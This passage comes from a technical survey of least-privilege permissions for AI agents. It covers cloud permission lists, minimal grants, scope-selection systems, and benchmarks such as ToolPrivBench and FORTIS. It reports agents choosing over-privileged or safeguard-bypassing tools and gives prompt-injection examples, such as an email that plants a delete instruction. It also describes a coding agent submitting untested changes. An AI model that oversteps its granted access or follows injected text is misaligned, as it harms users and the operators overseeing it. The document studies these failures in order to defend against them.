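Evidence of excess permissions suggests that customers may not use the precision AWS offers. Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted more than 40,000 permissions across the major clouds and found that identities used only 1% of those they held. An unused permission may still be needed, since a company may go years without restoring a backup. But the Lambda study, which compared permissions with the code rather than with recent use, also found a large excess.

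Precise action names alone don't prevent excess permissions. One application in the Lambda study, a task manager, had five functions that shared a policy listing six database actions by name. Each function needed only one of those actions but could perform all six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Giving each function its own policy, with only the action it needed, would have prevented this. Of the 789 applications in the study, 699 used a single policy for all their functions.

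A large inventory is also a greater burden for AWS than for most developers. AWS has to define and maintain more than 18,000 actions, but 77% of the applications in the study needed four or fewer. Their developers only had to find those few, and they could avoid the search by using a wildcard. Better tools for finding permissions would therefore probably help more than a shorter list. AgentCore inventories are smaller. AWS caps a policy engine at 1,000 rules, according to *Limitations*, and an operator with a few dozen tools can reasonably consider each one.

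Agents make the search harder, because a tool like PrivLess can't work out from code which permissions they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. Excess permissions are more dangerous in an agent than in an ordinary program, because a prompt injection can direct the agent to use them. Agents also use excess permissions without an attacker. The paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

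They propose starting an agent with few permissions and letting it acquire more for a limited time, with each addition counting against a budget. To set how much each one counts, they suggest reducing classifications such as AWS's access levels to three classes, weighted 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing permissions. They have not tested the scheme, and the weights are only illustrative. The weight for reading is the same however sensitive the data is, so a separate rule forbids an agent from combining private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside in one session.

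## Google's and Microsoft's permission lists: ranking permissions

Least privilege assumes that, among the permissions sufficient for a task, one grants less access than the others. Google and Microsoft publish permission lists that make it possible to check this assumption.

Google and Microsoft both use OAuth, as Railway does for third-party apps. A scope is a named permission that an application asks the user to grant. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, whatever the amount or recipient.

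An API consists of methods, each of which performs one operation. For each of its APIs, Google publishes a file that lists the scopes each method accepts (*Use the Discovery API*). For example, the method that enables a Google service for a customer's project accepts either `service.management`, which is for managing the configuration of services, or `cloud-platform`, which is for seeing, editing and deleting the customer's Google Cloud data. Google lets the developer choose between them. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) counted 23,852 methods in 517 Google APIs. Of the methods that list any scope, 46% accept more than one, and the maximum is 73.

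Microsoft Graph is the API for data in Microsoft 365, such as mail, files and user accounts. An application needs permissions from a user or an administrator to reach this data, and Xu counted 919 such permissions. A delegated permission lets the application act for a signed-in user, while an application permission lets it act as itself. Microsoft explains that the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` lets an application read only the files its user can already read. The same permission name therefore covers many more files for an executive than for a trainee.

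Microsoft gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4 and marks whether an administrator must consent to it. Google has no such scale, but it marks some scopes as sensitive. Because many scopes overlap, it advises developers to use a non-sensitive one.

### Several minimal permissions for one task

Xu compares permissions without assigning levels. Let *M(s)* be the set of operations that a scope *s* permits. A scope *s* is no larger than a scope *t* if *M(s) ⊆ M(t)*, so *t* permits everything *s* does. An application can hold several scopes at once, so Xu also compares grants, which are sets of scopes. A grant permits every operation that any of its scopes permits. It is sufficient if it permits everything the task needs, and minimal if no sufficient grant permits a proper subset of its operations.

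A task can have several minimal grants. Suppose a task needs only operation *a*, and the only two scopes that permit it cover {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Both scopes are minimal because each is sufficient and neither contains the other, so least privilege gives no reason to prefer either.

Xu found such a case in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. An agent can read the metadata of BigQuery projects with either of two scopes.

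| Measure | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

`bigquery` covers fewer methods and services than `cloud-platform.read-only`, but more methods that change something. If a prompt injection took over the agent, `bigquery` would let it alter the company's datasets, while `cloud-platform.read-only` would let it collect data from 27 services. A company with good backups and many confidential records should probably prefer `bigquery`. Google describes `cloud-platform.read-only` as viewing data, so it is odd that 61 of its methods are counted as making changes. Some of these are probably reads, because Xu identifies changes mainly from the type of web request, which is an imperfect guide.

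### How often the conflict occurs

Xu generated tasks from the permission lists. A Google task was the full set of methods for one type of resource, and a Graph task was a group of operations whose addresses begin the same way. Of the 2,822 Google tasks, 3.2% had more than one minimal grant. On Graph, 29.8% of the 493 tasks for delegated permissions on work accounts had more than one, as did 30.7% of the 450 tasks for application permissions. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes for each service. Real agents might encounter tasks with more than one minimal grant more or less often than these rates, but nobody has published a record of the tasks agents perform.

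The gap between the widest and narrowest minimal grant is typically moderate, with a median ratio of 2.0 on Google and 3.6 for Graph's delegated permissions, but it can be much larger. An agent that edits messages in a Microsoft Teams channel can hold a minimal grant that reaches six operations or one that reaches 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the narrowest minimal grant reaches 248 operations and the widest reaches 12,247.

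Google and Microsoft could remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission that covers only the operations the competing grants share. Those operations always include the task, so the new permission would be enough for the task and smaller than either grant. Microsoft has been adding narrower permissions, such as `AppRegistration.Create`, which AdminDroid describes. Developers may have to look for them. *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) first suggests writing code that lists every permission.

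A narrower permission can also be part of a new conflict, because an application may need to combine it with another. An agent that manages application registrations can hold `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 243 operations, including 153 that change something. It can instead hold `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All`, which together reach 297 operations, only 20 of which change anything.

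On Google, an agent that acquires scopes one step at a time rarely ends up with more access than its whole task requires. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows in which a program took the narrowest available grant at each step, and at least 98.8% ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow. The difficulty is mostly in choosing the scope for a single step, as with BigQuery.

### Choosing by the number of methods

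*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this choice automatically. The system sits between an agent and services such as Gmail, and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. It uses each service's documentation to determine which methods each scope permits, then builds a hierarchy in which one scope is above another if it permits all the other's methods.

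The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the methods it intends to call. MiniScope finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that are new. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent has only read access at that point, so its new plan triggers a request for full access to Gmail, which the user can refuse. MiniScope can't stop an injected call that falls within a scope the user has already approved.

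Choosing the smallest scope for each method separately doesn't always give the smallest total, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore treats the choice of scopes as a single optimisation problem. It counts the methods each scope permits, then finds the set of scopes that covers every planned call with the lowest sum of these counts.

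This measure resolves every conflict between minimal grants except an exact tie, but it treats all methods as equally risky. Reading a calendar's settings counts as much as deleting the calendar. The rule would choose `bigquery` based on the totals in the BigQuery table, even though `bigquery` has more than twice as many methods that change something as `cloud-platform.read-only`. However, MiniScope solves for each service separately. If it counted only BigQuery's own methods, the other 26 services that `cloud-platform.read-only` reaches would not affect the choice.

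Ranking scopes by how many methods they permit also ignores which data those methods apply to. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events in general and another for reading only public events. The public-events scope permits more methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. An agent that needed only public events could therefore end up with the general scope, which also gives access to private ones.

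The sum is also flawed because it counts shared methods twice. Suppose two scopes together cover a plan, and each permits ten methods, eight of which are in both. Together they permit 12 methods, but the sum counts 20. MiniScope would therefore select a single scope with 15 methods instead, even if it permitted those 12 and three more. That choice isn't minimal by Xu's definition.

Zhu and colleagues let developers change the score that MiniScope minimizes, so a developer could give more weight to deletions or private data. They also tested language models in place of the solver, and proprietary models chose the optimal scopes 70% to 83% of the time. "Optimal" presumably means the lowest score under MiniScope's own scoring. If so, a model that chose a read-only scope with more methods was marked wrong.

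### Whether agents choose the less powerful tool

Scopes limit what an agent can do, but within those limits the agent still chooses its tools. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice by ranking 174 tools and 60 skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, on five levels, from observation only to bulk or administrative operations. The ten models tested did not see the levels. Each of the 600 requests had exactly one skill at the lowest sufficient level. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the requests, mostly by choosing a more powerful skill than necessary.

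In a second test, the models received a skill and had to choose tools for it. They failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests. These rates are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues count any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, which would include unnecessary but harmless tools.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier. They also first rated 3,600 existing tools on five levels, from L1 for reading public data to L5 for destructive or security-critical operations. But they used these levels only to find areas with many powerful tools, from which they derived eight domains such as databases and healthcare. They then wrote new tools for the test and labelled each one "standard" or "risk".

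Every scenario has three standard tools and three risk tools, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard tools include the adviser's enrolment form and the registrar's system, while one of the risk tools forces the enrolment through without the usual checks. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error and a second call succeeds, whereas risk tools succeed on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a risk tool before it has tried all three standard ones.

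Across 11 models, the over-privileged share ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. These models are older than today's strongest, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates. GPT-5.2 chose a risk tool immediately in five scenarios, after one standard tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. The rate also varied with the kind of privilege. Llama-3.1-8B chose a risk tool in 74.1% of the scenarios where that meant bypassing a safeguard, and in 28.3% of those where it meant affecting more users or systems than necessary.

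ToolPrivBench had no error-free version, so it couldn't isolate the effect of errors. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) added one. Qwen3-8B used a risk tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, and used one prematurely in 56.6% when there were errors. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such effect, so its problem was its initial choice of tool.

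Training can reduce the problem, but general safety training isn't enough. After Yang and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests, one of them chose risk tools in 60.7% of scenarios, up from 50.4%. Training aimed directly at privilege lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

### A label compared with an instruction

Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, telling the agent how powerful each tool is. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions. The first used an ordinary prompt. The second used a prompt with instructions to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same privilege level first. The third kept the ordinary prompt but labelled each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The fourth combined the labels with the instructions. The fifth was a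 control, in which the labels gave each tool's typical response time instead.

The table shows how often each model used a risk tool before trying every standard one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Label | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
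| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The privilege label helped every model that had much room to improve. The response-time label helped none of them, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. The instruction worked considerably better than the privilege label on the three Qwen models and about equally well on DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2. Llama appears to do better with the privilege label, but it completed 45.2% of tasks, down from 82.0%, often because it called tools that didn't exist.

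The table overstates the label's benefit because it doesn't count an agent as premature if it tries each standard tool once before turning to a risk tool, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. In one example, a user asked Qwen3.5-397B to publish an article. With the ordinary prompt, it turned to a risk tool after one error. With the label, it tried all three standard tools and then used the same risk tool. With both the label and the instruction, it retried the original tool, which worked.

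A better measure is how often an agent finishes the task without using any risk tool. The instruction produced a higher rate than the label on all eight models. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate was 18.8% with the ordinary prompt, 21.5% with the label, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both. But the instruction had an advantage because it also included advice to retry, and retrying always works in this test. An instruction only to prefer less privilege might have done worse.

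The label doesn't have to be precise. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios and two Qwen models, a cost of low, medium or high worked at least as well as the ten-point cost. Labels kept most of their benefit when 30% of the costs were random. The class alone helped the smaller model but not the larger one.

### What a single scale leaves out

The researchers made sure these experiments had clear right answers. Yang and colleagues' reviewers discarded any scenario in which "the privilege contrast is ambiguous", and Li and colleagues designed their levels to give a unique minimum. This is reasonable in a test of restraint, since it would be unfair to penalize an agent when there is no right answer. Even so, Xu notes that reviewers of FORTIS disagreed on seven of 200 sampled labels, mostly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones gave the agent less privilege.

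The labels in the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues were also clear-cut, with costs that separated standard tools from risk tools in every scenario, so their benefit may not carry over to cases like BigQuery. Labeling `cloud-platform.read-only` "read" and `bigquery` "write" would steer an agent towards the first, which reaches 27 services, even if the operator was mainly worried about a leak.

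Xu found that Microsoft's four levels give the same level to 67.4% of the conflicting pairs of minimal grants for delegated permissions on work accounts. Most of this reflects how coarse the scale is, because 61.0% of pairs with a clearly smaller member also tie. For example, `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` both allow an application to create permission grants, and both have level 4, although the first reaches 355 operations and the second 11. This tie is defensible, although Xu presents it as information the level loses, because an application that can create permission grants may be able to expand access well beyond those 11 operations. The AWS actions that change access policies are similar in this respect.

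A scale with more levels would break more ties, but some of them arbitrarily. Xu compared pairs of conflicting grants by four measures: the operations permitted, the operations that change something, the services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. At least two of these measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the Google pairs and for 15.7% to 23.4% of the pairs in Graph's two main modes. A single number would not show which measure determined the ranking.

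A score based on minimality also doesn't capture differences between minimal grants. Xu gave six models the minimal grants for 285 Graph tasks, mixed with larger ones, and asked for the grant with the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of their choices, another available grant was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. In a separate test with only minimal grants, the models chose the narrowest 54.6% of the time, and 79.9% when told how many operations each grant permits.

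Xu recommends showing the competing grants to whoever approves the request. That would suit an administrator better than an ordinary user. Participants in Yan's experiment approved most of the overreaching actions their standing rules referred to them, and choosing between two BigQuery scopes is harder than judging a single action. An operator could instead write the preference down once, for example that an agent that reads strangers' messages gets the grant with the fewest operations that change or send anything.

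## Sorting 177,000 tools by function

AWS, Google and Microsoft each name the operations of their own services. Agents also use tools from thousands of unconnected developers, who name them as they like, so anyone who wants to compare these tools needs categories that don't come from a single company. NIST published two sets of such categories in August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts. The participants identified seven ways to structure a taxonomy of agent tools:

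- **Functionality:** what the tool lets the agent do.
- **Access patterns:** whether the tool reaches outside resources, and whether it can write to them.
- **Risk:** how severe the possible harms are, whether they linger, and whether anyone can reverse them.
- **Reliability:** how consistently a given model can use the tool, and how dependable the tool itself is.
- **Modality:** whether the agent uses the tool through plain text, robot commands or some other form.
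- **Monitoring:** how easily somebody can observe the tool's effects.
- **Autonomy:** how much the agent may do with the tool without the user stepping in.

Some of these depend on more than the tool. For example, the risk of an email tool depends on whose mailbox it opens, and its autonomy depends on how the operator has set up the agent. NIST developed tables for two of the approaches, functionality and access patterns, but didn't settle on one.

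### One email agent in two tables

The function table sorts tools by what they let a model do.

| Purpose | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal databases, monitoring, internet search |
| Reasoning | Planning | Breaking down tasks, path-finding |
| Reasoning | Analysis | Scratchpads, calculators, simulations |
| Reasoning | Resource management | Memory, self-management |
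| Action | Authentication | Logins, wallets |
| Action | Computer use | Operating websites and applications |
| Action | Running code | Code interpreters, file operations |
| Action | Software extensions | Calendars, social media APIs |
| Action | Physical extensions | Robotic arms, laboratory tools |
| Action | Human interaction | Phone calls |
| Action | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, other companies' agents |

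The access table sorts whole agents by what they can change and whether their environment is trusted.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from retrieved documents | Using one application's interface or API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

An agent might search a user's mailbox, plan its replies on a scratchpad and send them. In the function table, the search is a sensor, the scratchpad is an analysis tool, and sending is an action. The type of action is less clear. Sending is a software extension if the agent uses the mail service's API and computer use if it operates the webmail page, but in both cases it is arguably human interaction because a person receives the message.

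The agent has a single place in the access table. It can send mail but not run arbitrary code, so its write access is constrained. Strangers can write to the mailbox, so its environment is untrusted. This puts the agent in the same cell as browser use. If the operator removed the sending tool, the agent would move to the cell for deep research. If the operator instead limited it to mail between colleagues, it would move up to the trusted row. An operator would make either change for safety, and both show up in the access table, but only the removal of the tool shows up in the function table.

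Neither table separates an email to a colleague from an email to an outsider when one agent can send both, so neither is detailed enough for the policy in the earlier example of 100 emails. The function table also groups internal databases and internet search together as sensors, although a database can give the agent private data and a web page can give it a prompt injection. An operator who labeled both tools only as "sensor" couldn't write the rule from Parkinson and colleagues against combining them with a channel to the outside.

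NIST presented the tables as a baseline for others to adapt, and suggested adding more levels of write access and trust. In 2026 it asked for public comment on agents' security, identity and authorization, according to its AI Agent Standards Initiative page.

### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein (2026) applied the scheme to public MCP servers in *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added servers from the Smithery registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discarded those that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers, and extracted 177,436 tools from their descriptions. The dataset doesn't include tools that companies built for their own agents or never documented.

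To classify each tool, the same model received the tool's name, description and input format, along with a summary of the server, and returned the number of one of the 11 types in the function table. The types are broad. In one example from Stein's instructions, `execute_trade` counts as a software extension, the type that also covers calendars. "Wallet operations" come under authentication, so a cryptocurrency transfer could end up in the same type as logging in.

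Stein reduced the access table to a distinction between narrow-purpose and general-purpose tools. Narrow-purpose tools work in a constrained environment, such as one company's API, while general-purpose tools work in an open one, such as the web or a whole file system. The model labeled each server, and every tool on the server inherited its label. For example, the Desktop Commander server offers tools for reading a file and for running any shell command, and both therefore count as general-purpose.

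There are no public records of which tools agents call, so Stein used download counts from npm and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python packages. The counts covered 3,854 of the servers, which had 42,498 tools between them. Download counts measure installations rather than calls, and they leave out remote servers and connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

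Stein also counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose users download two servers 100 times each. One has a single search tool, and the other has one tool for reading a web page and nine for actions such as clicking and typing. Only half of the downloads are for the server with action tools, but those tools account for 900 of the 1,100 tool uses, or 82%. Servers that control a browser tend to split their work into many small action tools, so the method probably overstates action's share of what agents do. The trend in that share is more reliable than its level, unless the typical number of tools per server also changed.

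### More action, in more open environments

Action tools rose from 27% of monthly use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, gives the starting figure as 24%. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein attributes most of the shift toward action tools to those that operate a browser or a computer.

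What developers publish looks quite different from what people download, as the totals for the whole period show.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

A few servers account for most of this difference. On npm, 13 servers received 79.3% of all downloads, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably change the results. This concentration also makes the results easy to check, since one person could read the documentation for all 13 in an afternoon.

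The ability to act and access to open environments tend to go together, which matters for permissions. Servers that could act accounted for 94% of general-purpose server downloads, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser tool can download a needed file or malware. The more agents rely on general-purpose tools, the less anyone can learn from a list of tool names. Stein expects the method to stop being useful altogether if agents start building their own tools as they need them. That is plausible, because 62% of new servers in February 2026 showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025.

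### Stakes by occupation, and the case of payments

A calendar entry and a stock trade are both actions, so Stein measured the stakes separately, using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model matched each tool to one of 12 areas of work, then to a narrower cluster, and then to one of 18,796 tasks, which O\*NET links to occupations. A survey had asked people in each occupation how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein called an occupation high-stakes if it scored above 75 out of 100 and medium-stakes if it scored from 50 to 75.

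Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools than the overall pattern would predict for such high-stakes work. However, that pattern is weak and explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

This measure rates the job, not the tool. Stein notes that medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions, so a high-stakes occupation can have fairly harmless tools. Conversely, a server Stein gives as a low-stakes example can grade students in bulk, which the students would probably consider high-stakes. An occupational average is reasonable for finding the parts of the economy where agents are gaining influence, but an operator shouldn't use it to decide whether a particular call needs approval.

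Payments got a closer look, as part of a collaboration between the Institute and the Bank of England. Stein had the model place each server on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show information, such as invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, but not pay |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
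| 4 | Pay directly, as with a blockchain transaction |

Stein found that the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and less regulated. The main purpose of this kind of monitoring is to give early warning. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

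The payment scale is much closer to a set of risk classes than the function table is. An operator could let an agent view invoices freely, require approval for payments through Stripe and forbid direct transfers, but would still need a condition on the amount, as in AWS's refund rule. The scale works only because Stein designed it for one domain and one concern. A scale for medical records or building controls would need different levels.

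### How far people agree on the labels

Stein checked the model's labels against those of 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning, who labelled random samples of 100 tools or servers each without seeing the model's answers. The percentages below measure agreement between the people and the model, while the kappas measure agreement among the people.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa among people |
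|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Type, where the purpose matched | 85% | 0.5 |
| Area of work, for tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Level of payment autonomy | 83% | 0.42 |

The 85% agreement on type covers only the tools whose purpose a person and the model had already agreed on. Multiplying it by the 81% agreement on purpose suggests that they gave the same full label to about 69% of tools.

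Percentages like these can be flattering, because people who guess will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* the rate expected by chance, then

*κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters by averaging agreement over every pair of raters.

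The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, a model judged whether a simulated user had behaved properly in 100 runs. It agreed with a human on 77% of them, but kappa was only 0.142. The human had passed 90 of the runs, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.

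Stein's kappa of 0.3 for generality means that two raters would agree on about 78 of every 100 servers, assuming each rater labels 20 of them "general" (about 21% of the servers in the dataset are general-purpose). Two raters who guessed at that rate would agree on 68 servers, with both saying "general" for 4 and "narrow" for 64. A kappa of 0.3 puts real raters 30% of the way from 68 to 100.

Suppose an operator requires approval for general-purpose servers and lets the rest run freely. The two raters disagree about roughly 22 servers, 11 in each direction. Of the 20 servers that one rater would send for approval, the other would let 11 run without it. A risk class that depends this much on who did the labelling is a weak safeguard. The split into perception, reasoning and action has a kappa of 0.7, and a similar calculation suggests that a second person would confirm about four out of five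 "action" labels. That is good enough for a first draft of an inventory, but somebody should review the labels before an operator relies on them to let any tool run freely.

The weak kappa is less of a problem for Stein's own conclusions than for a permission system. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in a national or monthly total, and a stable bias has little effect on a trend. In a permission system, an unnecessary prompt for one tool doesn't make up for a dangerous tool that runs without one.

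Part of the difficulty is probably that "open environment" is a matter of degree. A server for GitHub reaches one company's API but also the files of millions of strangers. Missing documentation makes classification harder. One example in Stein's instructions is a server with almost no description, which the model was told to label general-purpose but unrelated to payments. This is sensible for counting payment tools because it avoids inflating the total, but a permission system should assume that an undocumented server might be able to make payments.

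### Better definitions and finer classes

People can agree more closely than this. In Yan's project, three people labelled 120 MCP tools by what they do (such as delete, send or spend), by the sensitivity of the data, and by whether they affect anyone besides the user. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was 0.88 for the kind of action, and kappa was 0.89 for the other two, even though the sample deliberately included ambiguous tools. Agreement was probably higher because "delete" and "spend" describe concrete consequences. A tool could also have several action labels, so nobody had to decide whether an email is a software extension or human interaction.

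Even when people agree on labels, a model may not apply them consistently. Yan ran the model ten times on each of 20 tools. It gave the ten clear tools the same labels every time, but gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels on different runs. Sending low-confidence labels to a person helped only a little, because most of the model's mistakes had high confidence scores. This review cut the share of tools that wrongly escaped a "never" rule from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

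*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes another way to catch doubtful labels. Three models rate each tool's risk from 1 to 5 from its name and description, and a person reviews the tool if the ratings differ by two or more levels. The rule misses mistakes that all three models share. It also does not flag one-level differences, including those between level 3 (persistent writes) and level 4 (irreversible actions), where many operators would start asking for approval.

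Most use now falls under "action", so Stein suggests that future monitoring should divide actions further, for example by how reversible or consequential they are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) have since tried this for reversibility in *Can You Undo It?*, sorting 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes, R0 to R4. An action is in R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small leftover difference that the user accepts. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later, because anyone who has read it may still remember it.

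These definitions are much more precise than "action", but they were still hard to apply. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving a model's suggestions in batches, and only 75 of the results matched the original draft. This isn't a reliable measure of agreement, because Sufi is a co-author and no independent person rated the tools. Of the 73 ratings that differed, 67 were higher than the draft. Some disagreements were about whether to count incidental effects, such as the notification sent when an agent edits a shared record. Under the rules, the notification doesn't count if the edit itself is recoverable, but a cautious reviewer could reasonably treat it as a disclosure. The model also wrongly proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

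### Names for what an agent did

All of these schemes classify tools before an agent uses them. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead presents Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy for describing what an agent has already done. It is for reading traces, the records of an agent's thoughts and tool calls, which can run to hundreds of steps.

The researchers started from 565 sentences about agents' behaviour in 20 research papers. A language model suggested a "verb + noun" code for each sentence, such as "execute code" or "update memory", and six of the researchers accepted, renamed or rejected each code. The resulting taxonomy has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. The actions include planning, reasoning, retrieval, executing and reflecting. For example, an agent handing in its work might be classified under the action "executing", the sub-action "terminating"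 and the leaf category "provide final answer".

Two of the researchers tested the codes on sentences from papers they had set aside. In an early round, their agreement (kappa) was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then spent about an hour and a half discussing ambiguous definitions and added rules for borderline cases. On 20 new sentences, kappa rose to 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. This is encouraging for anyone whose inventory has vague names, although 20 sentences is a small test. Their results for 90 passages show that real traces were harder to code.

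| Level | Raw agreement between people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 86% | 0.81 |
| 46 sub-actions | 48% | 0.44 |
| 120 leaf categories | 30% | 0.27 |

Language models agreed with one another more than the people did. Three models reached a kappa of about 0.65 on leaf categories for passages that all three had picked out. But in a separate check on 36 passages, each model chose the same leaf category as a human only 31% to 36% of the time. Models can evidently agree on a category that people wouldn't choose, which is a reason to be careful with risk labels that rest on agreement between several models.

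When Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, the actions and sub-actions stayed relatively stable, but new leaves continued to appear, partly because new behaviour keeps turning up. They expect this to continue and let users add their own leaves. The source material may also help explain why the leaf level remained unsettled, since research papers tend to describe what an agent is designed to do and leave out small steps visible only in a trace.

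The leaves also overlap. "Communicate refusal/inability" is a leaf under "grounding", the action for exchanges with the outside world, and "generate refusal" is a leaf under "executing". The codebook illustrates both with the same quotation, so two people could label the same refusal differently without either being wrong.

### Why a good description can be a poor permission

Gao and colleagues didn't design Act-ONOMY for setting permissions, and it would be awkward for that even if everyone agreed on its lowest-level categories. Much of it describes activity inside the model. An operator can't usefully forbid "reasoning" or require approval for "reflecting", because these can happen without a tool call for the check between the model and its tools to block.

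The taxonomy groups the tool calls it covers by their role in the agent's work, and calls with the same role can have very different effects. The leaf "issue operational commands" covers API calls, so it would include both the request that deleted PocketOS's database and a harmless request to Railway for the user's name. One name for both may be fine for somebody reconstructing how an agent went about a task, but it fails the test of fineness for a policy, because the two calls should get different decisions.

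A label for past behaviour can also depend on information that a permission check doesn't have or shouldn't trust. Running a script might be labelled "execute code" in one trace and part of an evaluation in another, depending on what the agent wrote about its purpose and what it did next. A permission check has to decide before the agent takes its next step. If it relied on the agent's stated purpose, the agent could get a different decision by describing the same command differently. AWS's 90-day refund rule has the same weakness.

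Descriptions of past behaviour still help operators decide which rules to write. In one trace, a coding agent wrote that it should test its changes, found that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted them anyway. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 traces for the same pattern and found it in four of the 16 failed tasks and one of the 16 successful ones. The sample is too small to show that the habit causes failures, but an operator who noticed the pattern could reasonably block submissions until a test has run. That rule would need names for two kinds of tool call, "run tests" and "submit changes", and both can be defined without reference to the agent's reasoning.

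## The Model Context Protocol's four tool hints

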